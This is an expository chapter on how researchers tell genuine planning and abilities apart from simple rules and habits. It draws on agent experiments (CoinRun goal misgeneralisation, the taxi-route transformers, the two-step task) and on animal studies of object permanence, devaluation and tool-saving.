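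### Working out where a rule must fail

Researchers can sometimes work out from the task itself where a rule has to fail. Goldenberg, Garcowski and Beer did this in *May We Have Your Attention*, for a task in which an agent slides left and right to catch two falling objects. The agent sees only a narrow cone above it, and one object always lands before the other. A small neural network controls the agent, and the researchers produced these networks by simulated evolution, selecting the better ones in each generation and altering them at random.

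In 39% of random trials, the second object is out of view when the agent catches the first. Goldenberg and colleagues call these "object permanence" trials, after the understanding that things still exist when out of sight. The agent can often catch the second object without remembering it, by continuing in the same direction after the first catch until the other object appears. This fixed rule works on 78% of the object-permanence trials. It fails on the rest, which make up 8.4% of all trials, because the agent has to turn back. An agent that used the rule and did everything else perfectly would catch both objects in 91.6% of random trials, which would look like mastery of the task.

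One of the evolved agents roughly fits this description. It caught both objects in 97% of the trials that suit a slightly fuller rule (follow the closer object, then keep going the same way), but in only 46% of the trials where it had to reverse. It caught the first object in at least 93% of both kinds of trial, so most of the gap came from missing the second. An agent that followed the rule rigidly would never turn back for an object it couldn't see. Since this one sometimes reversed and caught the second object, it either had some other response as well or could still see that object in some of those trials.

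A weakness can be hard to notice if the trials that expose it are rare. In "unseen passing" trials, the object that will land first starts farther away and overtakes the other while they are too far apart for the agent to see both. An agent that sticks with the object that started closer chooses wrongly. Only about one random trial in a thousand is like this. The table compares three evolved agents with different numbers of neurons between their sensors and motors.

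| Neurons in between | Caught both objects, all trials | Caught both objects, unseen passing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 20% |
| 2 | 97% | 68% |
| 4 | 92% | 89% |

The agents' ranking on the rare trials is the reverse of their overall ranking. The top agent's failures on these trials lowered its overall performance by less than a tenth of a percentage point. They may also reflect a lack of practice, since Goldenberg and colleagues calculate that an agent would meet fewer than 0.3 such trials on average during its evolution. When they added one early on, average performance on this type of trial improved, although they evolved only four agents of each size this way.

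### The moved coin

Discriminating trials can also distinguish between two goals. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in CoinRun, the agents still ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but acts as though it had a goal other than the intended one. They distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

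The success rate is a poor way to detect this, because an agent that runs to the right often hits the coin by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent got the coin in 59.1% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a program that only moved right, with some random jumps. With so many levels, luck can't explain the gap of 3.6 percentage points, but an agent could gain that much just by avoiding monsters and lava. The agent's behavior after missing a coin is more revealing. In one level illustrated in the paper, it jumps against the right-hand wall while the coin is visible behind the agent.

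Langosco and colleagues used a baseline that is harder to write but fairer. They measured how often an agent would miss a coin that it treated as invisible, which accounts for the agent's skill at avoiding hazards. Even agents trained only with the coin at the end missed a visible coin somewhat less often than this, so seeing the coin probably had a small effect on them.

An agent trying to run to the right and one trying to reach the wall at the end would behave the same way in all these levels. To tell these goals apart, the researchers built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time. Yet the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so someone who looked only at those estimates would have wrongly concluded that the agent's goal was to reach the wall.

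The formal definition of goal misgeneralisation compares how probable an agent's path is under a mixture of goal-seeking agents and under a mixture of policies with no goal, so it doesn't require the agent to plan. In a small grid world, an agent that walked to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-seeking. The probability was 0.07 for an agent that had memorised a path and got stuck when its starting point changed. An agent with a stored move for every square could take the same path as the goal-seeker, and its probability would also be 0.9999.

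Adding discriminating levels to the training set can change which goal the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when they placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that agents trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level went on to collect coins anywhere.

### Bayesian triangulation

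An agent that doesn't reach hidden food may have lost track of the food or fallen off a ramp on the way. Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, describe a method for working out the cause from the agent's whole pattern of passes and failures.

As a much simplified example, suppose that an agent has an even chance of being able to navigate and, independently, an even chance of being able to keep track of hidden food. It fails a trial that requires both abilities. Three equally likely combinations remain, and in two of them it can't track food, so the probability that it can't is 2/3. It then passes a trial with the same route but with the food in view. It can therefore navigate, so it must have failed the first trial because it lost track of the food.

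The full method replaces these yes-or-no abilities with levels. Each trial has measured demands, such as the distance to the food and how long it stays hidden, and each agent has unknown abilities on the same scales. For memory, the model uses

probability of remembering = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − seconds hidden))

which is 50% when the agent's ability equals the demand. An agent that needs several abilities at once can't make up for a missing one, so the model multiplies their probabilities. It also allows for random errors and for biases such as a preference for turning left. A program then starts with no strong opinion about the agent and estimates which levels of ability best fit its results.

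To check the method, one group of researchers invented 30 agents and simulated their results on 2,188 tasks, most of which were controls that did not require tracking hidden objects. Another group, which didn't know the designs, inferred each agent's abilities and described about three-quarters of the agents correctly. One agent passed 53% of the tasks, a rate similar to that of another agent with a 50% chance of passing each task. But nearly all the first agent's failures were on tasks with lava, and the group correctly concluded that it could track hidden objects and had trouble with lava.

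The method failed on two agents that the researchers call fraudsters, because the group that didn't know their designs credited both with object permanence. Both agents go to where they last saw the reward, which works on every task except some that imitate an experiment with newly hatched chicks. In those tasks, the reward rolls away, the lights go out, and the reward rolls behind a wall in the dark. An agent that goes to where it last saw the reward ends up in lava. One fraudster passed 99% of all the tasks and the other passed 94%.

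Only 36 tasks tested object permanence in this way, compared with 550 of the other two kinds. Burden and colleagues conclude that the chick tasks need more weight when an agent does well on everything else. That would help, but a more basic problem is that their model didn't include the fraudsters' rule, so it could represent the fraudsters' failures only as noise or some small weakness.

If the model had included the rule, the likelihood ratio would have supplied the weighting. Suppose an agent fails all ten tasks that expose the rule. An agent that tracks hidden objects and passes 95% of such tasks would have about a 10⁻¹³ chance of failing all ten. Passes on the other tasks couldn't offset this, because both explanations predict them equally well. However, the model can only include a rule that someone has already thought of.

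### Tests that hide an ability

An agent can also fail a discriminating trial even though it has the ability being tested. Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2019), who introduced the Animal-AI Environment, list three principles behind experiments on animal cognition. The animal must already have the basic skills the task assumes, success must require the ability under study, and the experimenter must remove or control for other factors that could affect the result. AI benchmarks often don't account for basic skills, and an agent may then fail for reasons unrelated to the ability.

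The early studies of dogs and hidden objects had a similar problem, because the experimenter moved the reward in a container that distracted the dogs. Müller, Riemer and colleagues (2014), in *The use of a displacement device negatively affects the performance of dogs*, found that moving the object with a container made dogs do worse even when they could see the object move, so the container was at least part of the problem. *Now You See It, Now You Don’t* reports evidence for object permanence in dogs from other procedures, including one that tests whether an animal reacts to an outcome that should be impossible if hidden objects continue to exist.

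In the earlier calculation, a planner failed 10% of discriminating trials and the rule failed 80%, so each failure counted 8 to 1 against planning. Suppose a distraction raises the planner's failure rate to 60% but doesn't affect the rule's. Each failure then counts only 1.33 to 1 against planning. Six failures in a row would favour the rule by less than 6 to 1, compared with more than 260,000 to 1 without the distraction. A researcher who didn't know about the distraction would be far too confident that the agent couldn't plan.

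The same kind of obstacle has affected language models. In *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, Voudouris and colleagues write that models added large numbers poorly, partly because they process text in chunks that can group several digits into a single symbol. When researchers reduced this problem, the models' arithmetic improved greatly.

Control trials can help with both kinds of error. If an agent fails even when the food stays in view, its failures with hidden food are weak evidence about tracking. Other controls check for simple rules. In *Object permanence in rooks (Corvus frugilegus)*, an experimenter carried a worm in a cup behind a cardboard screen. A rook named Leo found the worm behind the correct screen, but he could have learned to go to whichever screen the cup had been behind. On two control trials, the experimenter moved the cup behind a screen but didn't leave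 the worm there, and Leo went to the cup both times. If we borrow the pass rates of 90% and 20%, two such trials favour tracking over that rule by about 20 to 1. Another rook, Fry, found the worm in only 3 of 18 trials, but she had developed a strong preference for the left screen, which could have hidden an ability to track the worm.

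## Changing rewards and routes after training

A planner chooses actions for their consequences, so it should choose differently when those consequences change. To test this, researchers train an agent, change either the reward or the route to it, and observe what the agent does before it has practiced under the new conditions. An agent that only stored which actions led to reward during training will keep taking them.

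### Outcome devaluation

Psychologists usually change the reward. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, describe the standard procedure, outcome devaluation:

1. An animal learns to press a left lever for pellets of one flavour and a right lever for pellets of another.
2. Away from the levers, the experimenter makes one flavour worthless, for example by pairing it with illness.
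3. The animal can press both levers again, but neither delivers any food. Psychologists call this testing in extinction.

Suppose each pellet was worth 1 to the animal. A model-free learner has stored a value of 1 for each lever. It hasn't touched either lever since the illness, so both values are still 1 and it presses the levers equally. A model-based learner has stored which flavour each lever gives. It looks up each flavour's current value, gets 0 for one lever and 1 for the other, and prefers the lever worth 1.

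Each part of the procedure rules out a different alternative explanation. With only one lever, the animal might press less because the illness had made it less hungry or less active, but when there are two levers, that should reduce pressing on both. If the animal fell ill right after pressing, a model-free learner could learn directly that pressing is bad. If the levers still gave food during the test, a model-free learner could discover the change by trial and error. For example, with a learning rate of 0.2, five presses for a worthless pellet would cut the lever's stored value from 1 to 0.33. In extinction, neither lever gives food, so the test gives the animal no reason to favour one over the other.

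Whether an animal passes this test depends on how much training it has had. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) reports that rats tend to stop pressing for a devalued food after moderate training but keep pressing after extensive training. It describes a 2005 explanation in which the brain runs both kinds of learning and relies on whichever gives the less uncertain estimate. On this account, stored values are unreliable early on but become more reliable with practice, so habit gradually takes over.

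### Devaluing a reward for a trained agent

*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) outlines a version of this experiment for AI agents. Researchers would train identical copies of an agent, some briefly and some at length, then either set the reward to zero without notice or tell the agent that the reward is worthless. Copies make better controls than a second group of rats because they differ only in what happened after copying.

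Extinction is also easier to arrange, because researchers can freeze the network's weights. If the agent has no other way to retain experience, it then can't learn from the test.

It is harder to inform the agent that the reward has changed. In most reinforcement learning, the training algorithm uses the reward, but the network never observes it. If researchers freeze the weights and then set the reward to zero, a planning agent and a habitual one will both behave as before because neither can detect the change. If the weights can still change, both can learn from the missing reward. The agent therefore has to learn the new value separately from the actions under test. For example, researchers could start it next to the devalued object and train it there with a reward of zero, then freeze the weights and return it to the start.

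Unlike a lookup table, a neural network uses the same weights in many situations, so training it next to the object may also change what it does at the start, even if it has no model of where its actions lead. The second reward, which keeps its value, helps to detect this. If the agent also goes for that reward less often, the extra training has probably just damaged its behaviour in general.

Telling the agent that a reward has changed works only if the agent can use that information, and training on such instructions can spoil the test. An agent that received hundreds of instructions like "the apple is worthless today" during training may have learned to go to the other object whenever it receives one. A language model may also have been trained on text that describes the procedure and its usual result, a concern Schulz and Scheuber raise about all published experiments. They suggest using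 new or reworded test items as a check.

### Blocked routes

Researchers can change where actions lead instead of changing the reward. The oldest such tests are detours. *The detour problem in a stochastic environment* (2017) adapts a maze that Edward Tolman's group used with rats in 1946 into a grid for human participants. Rewards in the grid are uncertain and the shortest path isn't the best one, so participants can't do well just by heading straight for the goal. The same paper describes an earlier experiment by Simon and Daw in which people moved through a virtual 16-room maze that kept changing. They knew its general structure, but after each change they had to relearn the layout to find the new shortest path.

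Getting past an obstacle isn't much evidence of planning, because an agent that just tries something else after hitting a barrier will often get through. A good detour test also blocks the route the agent would try next out of habit. Suppose three routes lead from a junction to some food, 10, 14 and 20 steps long, and the two shorter ones share their last stretch. The agent takes the shortest route, meets a barrier in the shared stretch and returns to the junction. A model-free learner has learned only that the 10-step route is bad, so it tries the 14-step route and meets the same barrier. An agent with a map can tell that the barrier closes both routes, so it takes the 20-step route next. Both agents eventually reach the food, so the test should measure which route the agent chooses first after returning to the junction.

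### An agent that stores where it will end up

An agent can pass a devaluation test without planning. Carvalho and colleagues review a method called the successor representation, in which an agent stores how often it expects to visit each state in future:

M(s, s′) = expected number of future visits to state s′, starting from state s and following the current policy

In the full definition, visits further in the future count for less. The agent also stores the reward R(s′) it gets in each state. The value of a state is then a simple sum:

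V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) × R(s′), summed over all states s′

The agent chooses by multiplying the visits stored in M by the current rewards, without working through a sequence of actions. If a reward changes, the values change immediately. But M summarizes whole routes and doesn't record the individual steps, so when one step starts to lead somewhere else, the agent can't work out which routes are now wrong.

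Ida Momennejad and colleagues used this difference in a 2017 experiment with people, which Carvalho and colleagues describe. Participants learned that room 1 led through room 3 to room 5, which paid $10, and that room 2 led through room 4 to room 6, which paid $1. They then relearned only the second half of each route, starting in room 3 or room 4. For some participants, rooms 5 and 6 had swapped rewards. For others, the rewards were the same, but room 3 now led to room 6 and room 4 to room 5. Finally, everyone chose between rooms 1 and 2, and room 2 was now the better choice in both cases.

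The table shows the values that three kinds of learner would give the two starting rooms, without discounting.

| Learner | After training | Rewards swapped | Routes swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | room 1: $10, room 2: $1 | room 1: $10, room 2: $1 (wrong) | room 1: $10, room 2: $1 (wrong) |
| Successor representation | room 1: $10, room 2: $1 | room 1: $1, room 2: $10 | room 1: $10, room 2: $1 (wrong) |
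| Model-based | room 1: $10, room 2: $1 | room 1: $1, room 2: $10 | room 1: $1, room 2: $10 |

After the routes change, the agent with the successor representation corrects its entries for rooms 3 and 4 because it visits them again. Its entry for room 1 still lists one expected visit to room 5 because the agent hasn't returned to room 1 since the change.

Outcome devaluation changes only a reward, so it can't distinguish the second row from the third. Carvalho and colleagues point out that the successor representation might therefore explain the older animal results as well as a predictive model does. On the earlier key-and-door grid, an agent using the successor representation would stay put once the exit lost its value, as the searching agent would. If someone moved the door, it would still head for the door's old location.

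People in the experiment adapted to both changes, but did significantly better when the rewards had changed than when the routes had. This looks like a mixture of model-based learning and something like the successor representation. It could also mean that people plan in both cases and learn new rewards faster than new routes. Momennejad and colleagues added a condition to separate these explanations. They changed the rewards so that a previously neglected state became worth visiting. An agent using the successor representation should struggle with this change too, because it has little or no record of visiting a state its old policy avoided.

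Even an agent that passes both tests might not plan when it chooses. Carvalho and colleagues also describe models in which an agent updates its stored values by replaying memories during rest. Suppose a model-free learner finds out that room 3 now leads to $1 and later replays its memory of going from room 1 to room 3. Its stored value for room 1 will then fall, and it can choose correctly without looking ahead. Researchers can make this less likely by testing soon after the change, or rule it out in an artificial agent by switching replay off.

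### Taxi routes through Manhattan

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that a detour test exposed a weakness in navigation models that had looked nearly perfect. The models were transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, trained on routes between pickup and dropoff points from New York taxi records. Each route was a line of text giving the origin, the destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "south-west". The models learned to predict the next direction and never saw a map. The real street network had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

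One model was trained on shortest paths, one on shortest paths through a slightly distorted street network (to imitate traffic), and one on random walks. On new pairs of origin and destination, 96% to 99% of the models' routes were valid. The model trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path 97% of the time. For all three models, nearly 100% of predicted turns were legal.

Legal turns are weak evidence that a model has learned a map. Vafa and colleagues show why with a simplified version of Connect 4, in which players drop discs into seven columns and a move is legal unless the column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

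So they used a stricter test. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations are valid after both, and a model that tracks its location correctly should accept the same ones. The table gives the models' scores on this test, where 1 is perfect. It also gives the share of their routes that were valid when each turn had some chance of being replaced by a random legal one.

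| Trained on | Same place, same continuations | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Distorted shortest paths | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The shortest-path model's training routes average about 38 turns. If the test routes were about as long, a 1% chance of a detour at each turn would put at least one detour in roughly a third of them. Success fell by 30 percentage points, so the model seems to have failed nearly every time a detour took it off its route.

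Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by each model's directions. Even the random-walk model's map had streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. A map drawn from correct directions, with errors added at the same rate as the model's, was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the models were very far from recovering the street map.

Later work overturned that conclusion for one of the three models. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the internal activity of the random-walk model and found a highly accurate map. They could read off the taxi's current position with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections. When they edited the activity to move the taxi's encoded position to another intersection, the model usually chose a turn that was correct from there, so it was using the encoded position.

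The model failed because it lost track of its position on the map. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of activity, and when the signal for the true position weakens, the signal for a wrong intersection can dominate and lead to an illegal turn. Forced detours don't seem to cause this directly, since a single forced turn disturbed the model no more than an ordinary one. But forced turns usually lead away from the destination, and after many of them the taxi is often far from its goal late in a long ride, which almost never happened in training. The detour test therefore changed both the route and how familiar the situation was. When Beckmann and colleagues artificially strengthened the signal for the correct position, success on their version of the test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%.

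The original conclusion is much better supported for the two models trained on shortest paths. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read the position at only 12.7% of intersections in one model and 17.1% in the other, and the models passed 0.0% and 0.2% of their detour tests, respectively.

Having an accurate map doesn't mean that the random-walk model plans its routes. Beckmann and colleagues found one mechanism that favours legal turns and another, which they call a compass, that favours turns towards the destination. As they describe them, neither mechanism compares whole routes. A driver who knew only which turns were legal at each corner and roughly where the destination was could behave in much the same way.

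Changing the training helps somewhat. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that a transformer also trained to predict its own next internal state handled detours better than the alternatives it was compared with. In Beckmann and colleagues' comparison of two small random-walk models, this extra objective raised their measure of how well a model encodes streets from 81.9% to 94.8%, but detour success only from 77.5% to 78.5%.

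### The two-step task

Devaluation gives researchers only a few informative choices per animal, because an animal soon stops pressing when no food comes. The two-step task, popular since 2011, is designed to provide the same information on every trial. The subject first chooses between two actions, A and B. Action A leads to state *a* 70% of the time and to state *b* 30% of the time, while B does the reverse. In each state, the subject makes a second choice, which is either rewarded or not. The chances of reward drift slowly between 25% and 75%, so the subject has to keep learning.

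The informative trials are those with a rare transition. Suppose a subject chooses A, lands in state *b* against the odds, and gets a reward. A model-free learner credits the action it took and becomes more likely to choose A again. A model-based learner credits state *b*, which it can reach more often by choosing B, so it becomes more likely to switch. To put numbers on this, say both states had an estimated value of 0.5 and the reward raises *b* to 0.75:

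- value of A = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575
- value of B = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

The table shows what each learner tends to do next.

| Last trial | Model-free | Model-based |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | stay | stay |
| Common transition, no reward | switch | switch |
| Rare transition, reward | stay | switch |
| Rare transition, no reward | switch | stay |

People usually show a mixture of the two patterns.

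The success rate does not distinguish the model-free agent from the model-based one. Akam and colleagues simulated both with settings tuned to maximize reward. The model-free agent earned rewards on 55.8% of trials and the model-based agent on 55.7%. Neither did significantly better than an agent that made its first choice at random and learned only the second.

Planning gains so little because the first choice has little effect on the chance of reward. If the best option is rewarded 60% of the time in state *a* and 50% in state *b*, choosing A gives a 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 50% = 57% chance of reward, and choosing B gives 53%. The better first choice adds only 4 percentage points in this example, and to identify it the agent has to estimate drifting probabilities from single wins and losses.

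Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, also found that agents that relied more on planning earned no more reward, across a wide range of learning rates and degrees of randomness in choice. This was largely true of two later variants of the task as well. They point out that the stay-or-switch pattern can still measure how much a subject plans, even though the subject has no incentive to make the effort. When they redesigned the task so that planning earned more reward, people planned more without being told to. An agent that shows little planning on a test may therefore be able to plan but have nothing to gain from it.

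### Habits that look like plans

Changing the task so that planning earns more reward can make the stay-or-switch pattern unreliable as evidence of planning. Akam and colleagues simulated a simplified task of the kind that researchers were developing for animals. Common transitions happen 80% of the time, there is no second choice, and one state gives a reward 80% of the time while the other does so 20% of the time, with the two swapping every 50 trials. In this version, the model-based agent earned a reward on 64.9% of trials and the model-free agent on 59.4%. But the model-free agent also showed the stay-or-switch pattern, even though its learning rule ignores transitions.

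The cause is a correlation between what the agent already prefers and what happens next. Call an action correct if it usually leads to the state that currently pays well. These are the chances of each event after a correct and an incorrect choice:

| Event | After a correct choice | After an incorrect choice |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Common transition, no reward | 0.16 | 0.64 |
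| Rare transition, reward | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Rare transition, no reward | 0.16 | 0.04 |

A correct choice is rewarded 68% of the time and an incorrect one 32%, so an agent that earns a reward on 59.4% of trials must choose correctly on about 76% of them. Correct choices account for about 93% of its rewarded trials with a common transition, but only 44% of those with a rare transition. When the agent chooses correctly, it usually already strongly prefers that action and will probably repeat it whatever happens. It therefore repeats its choice more often after common rewarded trials than after rare rewarded ones, as a planner would, without having learned anything from the transition.

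Akam and colleagues confirmed that a correction proposed earlier removes the false signature. The correction adds a term to the analysis for the tendency to repeat correct choices. It also shrinks the true signature of the model-based agent by about a third, but that signature stays clearly visible.

No such correction works against an agent that uses the last reward as a cue. It follows four fixed rules:

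- After a reward in state *a*, choose A.
- After no reward in state *a*, choose B.
- After a reward in state *b*, choose B.
- After no reward in state *b*, choose A.

These rules never need updating, even when the rewards swap, and a well-trained animal could learn them as habits. An agent that follows them shows a strong planning signature with or without the correction, and earns a reward on about 60% of trials, slightly more than the ordinary model-free agent. Researchers can distinguish it from a planner by testing whether trials before the last one affect its choices, because a planner's choices depend on those trials and this agent's depend only on the last.

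A more sophisticated agent also passes that check. It assumes one of the two states is currently the good one and keeps a running estimate of which. Starting from even odds, one reward in state *a* makes it 80% confident in *a*, and a second makes it 94% confident. It then follows a fixed rule, choosing A if *a* is probably the good state and B if *b* is. It earned about as much as the model-based agent, and its choices looked very similar, even though it never uses a model of where its actions lead. Akam and colleagues could tell the two agents apart only by fitting detailed models to very large simulated datasets of 10,000 trials per session, and they expect the distinction to be harder to make with real animals.

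They don't think these habits explain most results with people, who typically do about 200 trials and hear in advance how the task works. Animals that train for weeks have far more opportunity to develop such habits, and so do artificial agents that train for millions of steps.

A planner can also be mistaken for a model-free learner. Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, discuss a planner that chooses a sequence of two actions, such as "left, then left", and carries it out without paying attention to the state in between. If the sequence ends in a reward, the planner chooses it again, even after a rare transition, so it looks model-free. This ambiguity arises only because the original task has just two outcomes, reward or no reward. Morris and Cushman removed it by using scores from −5 to 5 instead, and found that people both choose whole sequences and learn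 in the model-free way.

AI researchers who use the task face the same problems. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) criticises the task's use as a central test of Centaur, a language model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. Centaur did better than several baseline models on a version of the task that was presented differently. A model that predicts people's choices well should reproduce their stay-or-switch pattern, however it arrives at its predictions.

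### Reversing the transitions

The mimics rely on a fixed link between where the reward was and which action to take next. Akam and colleagues suggested breaking it by occasionally reversing the transitions, so that A starts to lead mostly to *b*. The rule "after a reward in *a*, choose A" is then wrong about half the time. A planner only has to update its estimate of where each action leads. The agent that tracks the good state would also have to track the transitions and learn the right action for each combination of the two, which is harder but possible.

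In *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* (2021), Akam, Rodrigues-Vaz and colleagues built this version for mice. A mouse poked its nose into a top or bottom port, which lit up a left or right port, and then poked the lit port for a chance of water. Seventeen mice completed about 230,000 trials. By the end of a block, they chose the correct port 68% of the time, and they adapted slightly faster when the transitions reversed than when the rewards did. They behaved very differently from mice trained with fixed transitions, which suggests that the two versions lead mice to use different strategies.

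The expected signature of planning also changed. A planner that is still learning where actions lead takes a common transition as a sign that it was right, so it tends to repeat the action even without a reward. The mice did this, but the combined effect of transition and reward on their next choice, which identifies planners in the original task, was indistinguishable from zero. Anyone relying on the old signature would have concluded that the mice didn't plan. The researchers instead simulated each strategy on the new task and compared the results with the mice's choices. A mixture of model-based and model-free learning fitted best.

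### Apes and ravens that save tools

Tool-saving experiments are among the best-known evidence for planning in animals. In a 2006 study by Mulcahy and Call, orangutans and bonobos first learned to get a reward from an apparatus with a tube or a hook. Later, with the apparatus blocked, they chose from the useful tool and three useless objects. They left the room and returned an hour later, or 14 hours later in one experiment, and could use the tool if they had brought it. In 2017, Kabadayi and Osvath ran a similar study with ravens, which learned to drop a stone into an apparatus or to trade a bottle cap with a human for food. The ravens waited 15 minutes or 17 hours. In two of the four experiments, the choice also included a small piece of food they could eat immediately.

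Choosing at random would succeed 25% of the time with four options and 20% when the food was added as a fifth. Both species scored well above chance in the main experiments, and both research teams concluded that the animals planned flexibly.

Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, simulated both studies with a learner that can't look ahead. It stores two kinds of number. One, v, is the value of doing behaviour B when it perceives S. The other, w, is the value of perceiving S at all. After each step from S to a new situation S′, it updates both:

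Δv(S→B) = α × (u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S→B))

Δw(S) = α × (u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S))

Here u is the inborn value of a situation, such as the taste of food, and α is the learning rate. The learner chooses each behaviour with probability proportional to e^v, so it usually picks the one with the highest value but sometimes tries others.

Lind set α to 0.2, the large reward to 6 and the starting value of every behaviour to 1. We ignore the small cost of acting here and assume that w starts at zero. On the first trial, the value of taking the tool drops from 1 to 0.8, because it leads only to the sight of the apparatus, which has no value yet. Using the tool then produces food, which raises w for the apparatus from 0 to 1.2. The value of taking the tool therefore rises to 0.88 on the second trial and 1.14 on the third, and it approaches 6 with enough practice. If taking the tool is worth 3 and taking each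 of three useless objects is worth 0.5, the learner takes the tool 80% of the time.

Without the second equation, taking the tool never leads to anything valuable, so its value sinks towards zero and the simulated raven takes the small food instead. Ruling out only this simpler kind of learning doesn't rule out associative learning in general.

Lind ran 500 simulated animals through each study. The simulations reproduced the main patterns, including the ravens' higher success, which came from more training with the tools and from earlier experience that the other objects were useless. The simulated animals also passed up the small food. The simulated ravens closely matched the real ones with bottle caps but did worse with stones. Lind suggests that the real birds benefited from years of experience with people and objects. The animals' starting preferences were unknown, so the comparison is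 only approximate. Lind concludes only that associative learning could account for the results.

Mulcahy and Call had anticipated an explanation of this kind. In their last experiment, two new apes got the reward just for bringing the hook back, without using it. If apes save tools only because a rewarded sequence includes picking them up, these apes should have learned to bring the hook too. They brought it on only 2 of 16 trials. The simulation matches this result less well than any other, which favours Mulcahy and Call's interpretation. The strength of this evidence is hard to judge, because it comes from two animals and the link between hook and reward may have been less clear to them. Lind could also have brought the simulation closer to the result by giving the behaviour a larger penalty.

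Osvath and Kabadayi replied to earlier critics by defining flexible planning as making decisions about a future one can't currently sense, in areas where one has no inborn predisposition. They chose tool use and barter to meet the second condition, because critics had dismissed other bird studies as specialised food-storing behaviour. Lind answers that the associative learner also satisfies this definition, although it can't simulate an outcome. If planning means working out consequences, the definition is too broad to settle the dispute.

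A devaluation test could better distinguish planning from learned preference. In both studies, the animals kept earning rewards for correct choices during the main tests, so they could go on learning. Lind recommends testing in extinction, without rewards, instead. An experimenter could let a trained raven eat its fill of the large reward, away from the tools, and then offer the choice once. In Lind's model, the stone would keep its high value until the raven used it again and got food it no longer wanted. A planner would leave the stone, and so would an agent using the successor representation. To tell those two apart, the experimenter would have to change what the stone can do.

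## Planning tests for language-model agents

Changing a reward or a route works best when researchers control the agent's training. They rarely control the training of language models, so they usually test planning by giving the model a problem and checking what it does. Most agent benchmarks score only the final state. With a formal model of the task, which specifies what each action requires and changes, researchers can also check every step and prove that some tasks are impossible.

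### Checking every action

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues write their standard for a valid plan with a transition function γ, which gives the state γ(s, a) that follows when the agent takes action a in state s and is undefined if the action is impossible there. From a starting state s₀, a plan with actions a₁ to a_T produces the states

s_t = γ(s_{t−1}, a_t), for t = 1 to T

The plan is valid if all of these states are defined and s_T satisfies the goal.

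Blocksworld, the standard block-stacking problem, shows why the middle of the plan matters. A robot arm can pick up a block from the table or unstack it from another block, but only if the arm is empty and nothing is on top of the block. It can then put the block on the table or stack it on a block with a clear top. Suppose block A is on block B, B and C are on the table, and the goal is to have B on C.

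The table compares validation with two kinds of end-state scoring. One uses a simulator that applies the effects of every action, even when the action is impossible, and the other uses a simulator that skips impossible actions.

| Plan | End state, no checks | End state, impossible actions skipped | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstack A, put A down, pick up B, stack B on C | pass | pass | valid |
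| Pick up B, stack B on C | pass | fail | invalid at step 1 |
| Pick up B, then the four actions in the top row | pass | pass | invalid at step 1 |

The two-step plan ignores block A completely and still gets full marks from the simulator without checks.

Whether the plan in the bottom row should count as a failure depends on the application. On most websites, an agent can click a button that doesn't work and recover without doing any harm, but a robot arm that grabs B from under A might knock the tower over. For safety reasons, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues chose to end the episode at the first impossible action, and they acknowledge that a more lenient rule would favour agents that act step by step.

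### Planning in advance and acting step by step

Their study, from October 2026, has 50 tasks in five domains. Three domains are standard in planning research: Blocksworld, Gripper (a robot carries balls between rooms) and Logistics (trucks and planes deliver packages). The researchers wrote the other two, which involve assigning internet traffic to servers and patients to hospital beds. In each domain, eight of the ten tasks are solvable. The shortest solutions take from 2 to 63 actions. The models were given each task in plain English, without the formal version used to determine whether they passed.

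The researchers ran 1,800 episodes. In 1,200 of them, a model was given one of six prompting strategies and had to either write its whole plan in advance or declare the task unsolvable. In the other 600, it acted one step at a time in one of three agent designs and could inspect the current state at any time. The table shows each model's best result on the 40 solvable tasks.

| Model | Planning in advance | Acting step by step |
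|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25% | 13% |

Acting in this environment never has to be harder than writing a plan. An agent can spend its first four calls retrieving the task description, the objects, the rules and the current state. It then has the same information it would have when planning in advance, so it can work out the same plan, carry it out and submit. For a task whose shortest solution is ten actions, following that solution takes 4 + 10 + 1 = 15 calls, and the agent may use 30. The environment has no randomness, so any valid plan will work when the agent carries it out. The drop from 78% to 40% must therefore come from the model or from the agent design around it.

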